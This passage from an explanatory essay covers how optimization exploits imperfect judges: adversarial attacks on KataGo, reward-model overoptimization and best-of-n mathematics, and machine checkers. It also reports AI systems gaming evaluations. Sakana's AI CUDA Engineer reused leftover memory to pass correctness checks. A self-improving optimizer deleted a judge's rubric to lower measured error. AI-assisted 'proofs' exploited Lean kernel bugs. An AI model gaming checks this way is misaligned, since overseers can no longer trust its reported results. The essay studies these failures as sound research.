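In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

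In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defenses. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table compares the adversary's training with the defended program's.

| Defense | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computing power |
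|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known attack positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated adversarial training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Repeated adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network type | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 91% in the first row came from an attack without loops. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo apparently played to capture one back, but the rules forbade the recapture. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. All the other attacks in the table used new kinds of loops.

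Repeated adversarial training is meant to find such variations in advance. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained on, but the final adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defense therefore helped somewhat, especially when combined with search. However, the final program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from.

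The third defense tested an idea from KataGo's developer, that the program's convolutional network might cause the weakness. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that rule could fail on large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. (Most of the 467% in the table went into the original adversary. The extra training used about 73% as much computing power as training the transformer did.) Convolutional networks therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, where a program meets only opponents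 with the same blind spots.

A person needs much less training than KataGo to defend against these attacks. Each loop surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones, and KataGo could defend by capturing that group first, which an amateur can do almost every time. Adversarial training seems to have taught KataGo to recognize particular loops rather than to use this general defense.

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough variety of attacks might eventually teach KataGo to defend itself. This would be difficult because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. They also suggest changing the program while someone is trying to exploit it. The original adversary needed about a million training games, nearly all against copies of KataGo that could not learn from their losses.

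## Picking the best of many answers with a reward model

IBM trained Watson's judge on clues with known answers, and AlphaGo Zero's judge learned from the results of real games. Most chatbot requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no answer key, so designers often use a reward model as the judge. This is a neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

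### How a reward model learns

To collect the training data, people read a prompt and two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice people made. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%, so training penalizes confident mistakes the most.

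The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Watson's confidence of 50% had a fixed meaning, so IBM could set a threshold at that level. A reward model is better suited to ranking, because it learns which answer is better rather than whether an answer is good enough.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

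The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It works well for such a crude method. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports results for WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions. Best-of-64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the proposer to score highly. One reason may be that 64 attempts visited many more websites. Even best-of-4 gave a significant improvement.

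Researchers compare different amounts of selection using KL divergence, which measures how far a system has moved from its original behavior. Each answer the new system gives is some number of times more likely than it was before, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that number over all the answers the new system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the system now gives only the better half of its old answers, each of them has become twice as likely, so the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

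For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Suppose the judge ranks every answer the proposer might give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. With n draws, an answer at rank *u* becomes *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely to come out, since any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank below *u*. The logarithm of that ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and the average of log *u* for the winner is −1/*n*. So

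KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3 nats, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per question.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the proposer flips a coin and the judge scores heads above tails. The best of 1,000 flips is almost certainly heads, but that only doubles the probability of heads, so the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The formula is nearly exact when the proposer is unlikely to give the same answer twice, which is usually true of long answers.

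### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the founding experiment on how hard a system can select for a reward model's scores before its answers get worse. Measuring this with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and defined an answer's true value as its gold score. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then used the smaller models to judge a language model's answers and measured how the gold score changed.

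The judge's score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Zero on the scale is the average before any optimization. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the judge and the method. The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

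The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, *α* − 2*βd*, is zero, which is at *d* = *α*/2*β*. To see what this means for n, take two imaginary judges that both have *α* = 1:

| n | KL (nats) | *d* | True score, *β* = 0.3 | True score, *β* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
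| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

The judge with *β* = 0.3 does best at about n = 43, and the judge with *β* = 0.2 at about n = 1,400. A modestly better judge can therefore make it worthwhile to sample many more answers.

Multiplying out the curve gives *αd* − *βd*². Each tenfold increase in n raises the KL divergence, *d*², by about 2.3, which subtracts about 2.3*β* from the true score. The gain, *αd*, grows only with the square root of the KL divergence, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Past the peak, each increase subtracts more than it adds, and the true score falls.

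Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart. As n grows, the winning answers look less like the reward model's training data, so its scores become less reliable. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because the winner's true quality still rises with n when errors are normal and unrelated to quality.

One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the judge picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, but the tornado's gold score was −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it gave the pothole 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, which is the right answer. The experiment measures how far a judge differs from the gold model used to train it, and doesn't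 measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

### Bigger judges, more data, bigger proposers

*β* fell smoothly enough as judges got larger to predict the peak score for a judge of a given size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the judges, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

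A proposer with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also almost the same. This is reassuring about stronger proposers, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately deceive the judge. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

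Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also fell later. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because a system can change its behavior in many ways that don't affect its score. When the team plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

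The problem persists without a separate judge. Some newer methods train the proposer directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods and found the same rise and fall in quality. A team using best-of-n can at least reverse the fall by choosing a smaller n, because selection doesn't change the proposer.

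### Why the shape of the errors matters

Engineers often limit KL divergence during training to keep a system close to its original behavior, so that it can't exploit the judge much. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because the system can raise its average score by giving a few answers that the judge greatly overrates and otherwise behaving as before.

Suppose the judge overrates an answer by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*³. If a system changes its behavior to give such an answer once in every *t* replies, its average score rises by at least one point, however large *t* is.

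| *t* | Old frequency of such answers | New frequency | KL (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

The KL divergence shrinks toward zero even though the gain in score stays the same, so a KL limit wouldn't prevent this. If the scores were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.013 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.16 standard deviations.

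The last column shows chi-squared divergence, which averages the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. It grows sharply when a system makes very rare answers much more common. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, Cassidy Laidlaw proved in 2025 that limiting this measure does bound the gap between score and true value, as long as the two are correlated well enough to begin with.

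Kwa and colleagues think the gold score fell in the 2022 experiment most likely because the judge's errors depend on true value. Heavy tails probably aren't the cause, since the open reward models they tested had mostly light ones. They give an example of how little dependence is enough. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. For mediocre answers (true value between −1 and 1), it adds normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so it is unbiased at every level of quality. Only about one answer in a billion has a true value of 6 or more, but more than one in 1,000 is a mediocre answer that scores that high by luck. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields almost only mediocre answers.

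Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to questions that have right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores are normal, the highest of n draws is roughly the group's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log *n*). With few draws, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many draws, the group with the wider spread wins. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up at about

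*n*\* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.3. Then *n*\* is about 260. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.15, *n*\* would be about 4.5 billion, and nobody would see the decline. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a judge fails in practice, and an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss it.

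### Choosing how much to trust the top score

One response to these problems, called hedging, is to rely less on the highest score. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(*λ* · score). Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3. With *λ* = 1, the system picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With *λ* = 0 it ignores the scores, and with a very large *λ* it behaves like ordinary best-of-n. Similarly, quantilizers choose at random from a top fraction of the options.

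Soft best-of-n requires engineers to choose both n and *λ*. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting. For each question, the method draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one so that there is always at least one answer, generates that many answers, and keeps the top-scoring one. This comes close to the best possible trade-off between the judge's score and KL divergence. In the case they analyzed, its KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal method with the same average score.

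Hedging helps only if the setting is right. The same team's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both a judge's score and a true score to find the setting where selecting slightly harder for the judge's score no longer raises the average true score. The team tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a judge they had altered so that within the top 5% of its scores, a higher score meant a worse answer. From about n = 50 onward, soft selection with the best *λ* gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Soft selection also avoided the decline in true score when the judges were small reward models that the team had trained on noisy comparisons. However, HedgeTune needs true scores, and a designer who could easily supply them wouldn't need the reward model.

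Yano and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't need true scores. It fits two bell curves to the judge's scores for one question, assumes the curve with the higher mean contains the right answers, and stops drawing answers at the estimated *n*\*. This assumption is risky because if the judge scores wrong answers higher on average, the method would treat them as the right ones.

### Checking only the top of the judge's scores

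Developers usually test a reward model on how often it picks the better of two answers, averaged over all kinds of pairs. But best-of-n uses only the reward model's top scores. With n = 64, the winner is in the top 1% of possible answers by score almost half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring tail calibration, or how good the highest-scoring answers really are.

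Gui and colleagues start from a curve *Q*(*u*), the average true value of answers at rank *u*. The expected true value of best-of-n is the average of this curve, weighted by the same *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) as in the KL formula, so it can fall with n only if *Q* falls somewhere. A dip in the top 1/1,000 of answers hardly matters until n is near 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues had stated that the true score changes direction at most once as n grows. Gui and colleagues showed that it can change direction as many times as *Q* does, but no more, so a single peak is guaranteed only when *Q* has a single peak.

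When an answer's true value has an upper limit and the judge's errors are independent of that value, the effect of increasing n depends on the error distribution. With normal errors, the chosen answer's true value keeps improving toward the limit. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average for answers picked at random. But if the judge is noisiest on bad answers, even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random. In one simulation where the true value fell, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

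Gui and colleagues then tested 13 real reward models on five kinds of tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, even best-of-2 was worse than taking one program at random, and by n = 32 accuracy had dropped by 8 to 17 points. One of these was Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores on chatbot answers Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed. Light tails across ordinary answers evidently don't guarantee that the top-scoring programs work.

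To test whether the measurement was useful, the team used half of the questions to choose a maximum n for each combination, then tested that cap on the other half. On the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with best-of-32. A version of soft selection did just as well, and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as tail calibration did. Tail calibration's main advantage is therefore that it shows which values of n are dangerous. It can't show that a judge is safe beyond the number of answers tested, because the judge's errors may lie further up the tail.

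### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a better judge, but not a neat formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer one. If a judge learned from *M* comparisons and the system may use a KL divergence of *K*, the largest possible gain in true score grows roughly as

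√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* passes log *M*, choosing from more answers can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better ones. Adding comparisons also has steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25%.

The team repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, *M* from 600 to 300,000, and n up to 8,192. For the smallest judge, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for a curve based on the square root of *M* and 57% for a straight line. A curve based on log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for that judge don't distinguish between it and the formula. For the larger judges, the formula predicted significantly better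 than the log *M* curve.

Engineers can't yet use the formula to choose n, because the full version multiplies *M* by the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and nobody knows how to measure that share. With 300,000 comparisons, a share of 1 would allow about 12.6 nats, or roughly 800,000 answers per question, while a share of one in 1,000 would allow about 5.7 nats, or roughly 800 answers.

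### A robot that picks from 75 actions

In most of these experiments, a bad choice only produced a bad answer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without hitting obstacles or human hands. A model proposed movements based on camera images and written instructions. A physics simulator acted as the judge, predicting the result of each movement and scoring it for safety and progress.

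A simulator is a useful judge for an experiment because researchers can give it known errors. Khattar and colleagues tried three: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, with n from 1 to 75.

On average, more candidates still helped. With the flawed judges, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect judge and 75 candidates, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The flawed judges therefore provided about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

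Results on some tasks got worse with more candidates. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The team chose these tasks because they showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 runs, so the results don't show how common such reversals are.

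The evidence on individual choices is stronger. Using saved candidates from the runs with position errors, the team removed every movement that the judge predicted to be unsafe and picked the highest-scoring one left. This selected an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75 candidates in the same situations. More candidates gave the judge more chances to find a movement that looked safe and productive but wasn't. A stricter safety rule based on the same predictions wouldn't help, because the judge had already predicted these movements to be safe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a similar risk in language models, where both the reward model and the safety filter can be wrong.

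Soft selection helped modestly. The table compares it with ordinary best-of-75 for each type of error, using the setting the team highlighted from the four they tried.

| Judge's error | Safe completion, ordinary | Safe completion, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
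| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because picking the best of four settings after seeing the results is also subject to the winner's curse. The best setting also differed between the three errors, so engineers would need some idea of how their judge fails before choosing one.

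## Programs and proofs checked by machine

A reward model estimates which answer people would prefer. A judge of computer programs or mathematical proofs can often do better by running the program or checking every step of the proof. Its scores don't become unreliable just because a candidate looks unusual. But this judge is also software and may have bugs, which a search that tries thousands of candidates can find.

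### Evolving programs against a test

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
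2. A language model proposes changes to one of them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The language model's parameters stay the same, but its prompts come to include high-scoring candidates from earlier rounds. Improvements therefore accumulate, and the optimization pressure can grow well beyond that of best-of-n, where each candidate is generated independently.

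AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by expanding its formulas and comparing every term with the definition of matrix multiplication. This check is exact, so a wrong method can't pass it by luck.

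Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a similar system in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer rewrote common machine learning operations to run faster on graphics chips, and Sakana reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. The evaluator ran the standard version and the candidate on the same input and compared their outputs and running times. Users soon tested the published programs and found that one with a listed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

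The search had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. The standard version ran first and left the right answer in memory. The candidate could then receive the same block of memory for its own output, so it could pass without doing all the work. One user showed this by running the candidate first, and it failed the check. Sakana apologized and said the system had found other exploits. The company strengthened the code that checks correctness and measures speed, which it said closed many of the loopholes. It also began revising its paper and results.

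Both companies used much the same loop, but Sakana's evaluator ran the candidate where it could access the answer. Given the winner's curse, a 150-fold speedup should also have prompted a closer look.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The kernel, which does the checking, is small compared with the rest of Lean. Suppose a proof has established a statement P and that P implies Q. Lean treats the implication as a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The kernel checks that the input is a proof of P, rather than of something similar, before accepting the result as a proof of Q. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps, and the kernel checks them all.

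Anything outside the kernel can propose a proof, including automated search tools and language models. The kernel ignores comments and explanations, so persuasive writing doesn't help an invalid proof pass. Resubmitting it doesn't help either, because the kernel applies the same rules every time.

If a bug lets a proposer get the kernel to accept one contradiction, the rules of logic allow the proposer to prove any statement, true or false.

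Lean rejects many correct arguments because it doesn't accept the skipped steps that human readers fill in. The proposer has to supply all the evidence, which makes checking easy but requires much more writing.

### A proof too long for anyone to read

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote it in 11 days, with occasional suggestions from a researcher about what to work on next. The computer-checked proof has 13 million lines, too many for anyone to realistically review by reading.

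The agents used a platform that divided the work into about 29,500 smaller theorems and checked each one separately, assuming the theorems it depended on. These checks alone couldn't establish the final result, since two theorems could, for example, depend on each other and both pass. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team then recompiled every theorem outside the platform and built the whole proof as a single project. The build would fail if the proof contained a placeholder for a missing step or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called the comparator replayed the proof through Lean's kernel and confirmed that it proved the intended statement. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted the proof.

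A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, which is still far less work than writing the proof.

Language models also acted as judges. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Mistakes like this could waste time but couldn't make the final proof wrong, because the kernel still had to accept it.

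*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Their version was one-seventh as long. The agents worked without the original platform or a researcher directing them, but they started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Anthropic could let such a large team organize itself partly because whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on how the agents found it.

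### What the kernel can't judge

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction in a version of Goldbach's conjecture that requires the sum of two primes minus the target to equal zero. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 up. The proof passed six kernel checks. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, 3 + 3 was the right answer for only one of them. He introduced the flaw deliberately,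 so the experiment doesn't measure how often such errors happen by accident.

There is now a lot of AI-written mathematics, some of it accompanied by Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with such code. The post argues that the code is useful evidence, but that readers need to run some tests before trusting it. In many cases, according to the post, nobody has done so systematically.

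The comparator makes the problem smaller. Someone writes the intended statement in a short reference file, and the tool confirms that the proof ends with exactly that statement. People need to read only the file and the definitions it uses. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't weaken the conclusion, because the kernel still checks that the proof establishes the reference statement. Reading the file is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about less familiar objects may depend on many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

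The same caution applies to the intermediate results. Anthropic's proof contains versions of several famous theorems that cover only the cases it needed, and its documentation warns readers not to cite them as proofs of the general theorems.

### Bugs in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

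In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Lean normally catches the error before the definition reaches the kernel, but a program can send a definition to the kernel directly. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug also worked against the comparator.

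Kumar had also checked the disproof with nanoda, which accepted it because of a second, unrelated bug that the disproof exploited. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug a week before the Lean report, but Kumar's copy was out of date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. This shows why independence matters, since lean4lean inherited the kernel's bug, while nanoda's separately written code had a different one.

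People disagree about how useful a second checker is. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and argues that storing proofs in a form that others can recheck takes a lot of memory for little benefit. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two bugs in two programs, and that users simply have to keep both up to date. Paulson seems right about the track record, but most of it comes from a time when people wrote proofs in good faith and AI wasn't searching for bugs, so it may be a poor guide to what second checkers will catch now.

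Other bugs turned up within weeks of the Collatz case:

- The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so the comparator was safe. Sakana's evaluator had a similar weakness.
- Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a faulty text-handling function outside the kernel. Lean's developers patched it.

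Proving an ordinary program correct leaves a similar gap. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a compression program that had a correctness proof and found a memory error in the Lean software that runs it.

Lean's developers responded by adding four extra proof-checking kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked Claude's proof. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have a bug, so the developers also translated con-leche into Rust, a programming language whose tools are unlikely to have the same bug.

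### A judge that did worse than chance

Most tasks have no exact test or formal proof, so developers often use a language model as the judge. This is risky in a self-improving agent, which repeatedly revises its own instructions or code and keeps the changes the judge approves.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) tested such judges on an agent that follows a written guide. In each round, a model proposed a revision to the guide and a gate decided whether to keep it. One gate compared the agent's answers with the correct ones, another used a language model's scores, and a third decided at random. The table shows how well the agent answered new questions with each final guide.

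| Task | Gate | Final score | Harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Known answers | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Language model | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |
| Factual questions | Known answers | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | Better language model judge | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Worse language model judge | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
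| Factual questions | Random | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |

On mathematics, the language model did much worse than random acceptance. Chen and colleagues ran each gate only twice on this task, but both runs with the language model scored lower than both random runs. Judging by the known answers barely beat random acceptance, so good judgment could raise the score only slightly here, while bad judgment could lower it a lot. On factual questions, even the better judge didn't beat random acceptance on the final score, but it had the advantage of never accepting a harmful change.

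Chen and colleagues explain poor judging with a simple model. A judge without an answer key solves the question itself and approves a candidate if the two answers match. Suppose there are *k* possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability *c*. It then approves a right candidate with probability *c*. It approves a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. The probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

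½ · (1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1))

This is better than a coin flip only if *c* is greater than 1/*k*, the success rate of guessing. The mathematics questions had five options, and Claude Sonnet, the main judge in the study, solved 26.7% of them. The formula gives 0.54, and the measured value was 0.49.

Shared mistakes make the judge less reliable. If this judge repeated the proposer's mistake 40% of the time, the last term would be 0.4 and the result would be 0.43. The judge would then prefer wrong answers to right ones, and selecting for its approval would make the agent worse. The judge that controlled the mathematics gate had a measured value of 0.425, though the experiment doesn't show that shared mistakes were the cause.

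In the model, checking an answer is no easier for the judge than solving the problem, so there is no verification gap. Chen and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't hold when the judge has a detailed rubric or outside evidence, or can check one step of a supplied proof.

Testing a judge on easy and hard questions together can also make it look better than it is. On factual questions, Sonnet scored right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time, but only 74% of the time when both were answers to the same question. Part of the higher figure came from giving higher scores to answers on easier questions, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

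Judges do better when developers have tuned them against known results. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) developed a judge that combined ordinary code with a language model's assessment, using clothes-shopping tasks with known scores. They then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to an agent that shopped for other products. On new tasks, the resulting agents bought exactly the right item 50.6% of the time, compared with 37.2% for agents guided by a fixed-rubric judge and 24.8% when the proposer scored its own work. The scoring rule was the same for clothes and other products, so the results don't show that a tuned judge would work with a new standard.

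### Fixed checks that outrank the model

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of using self-improving agents to review contracts, legal compliance and code. An early version tried to improve the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The test software silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's original 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The gate accepted the change, and only a human audit caught the problem.

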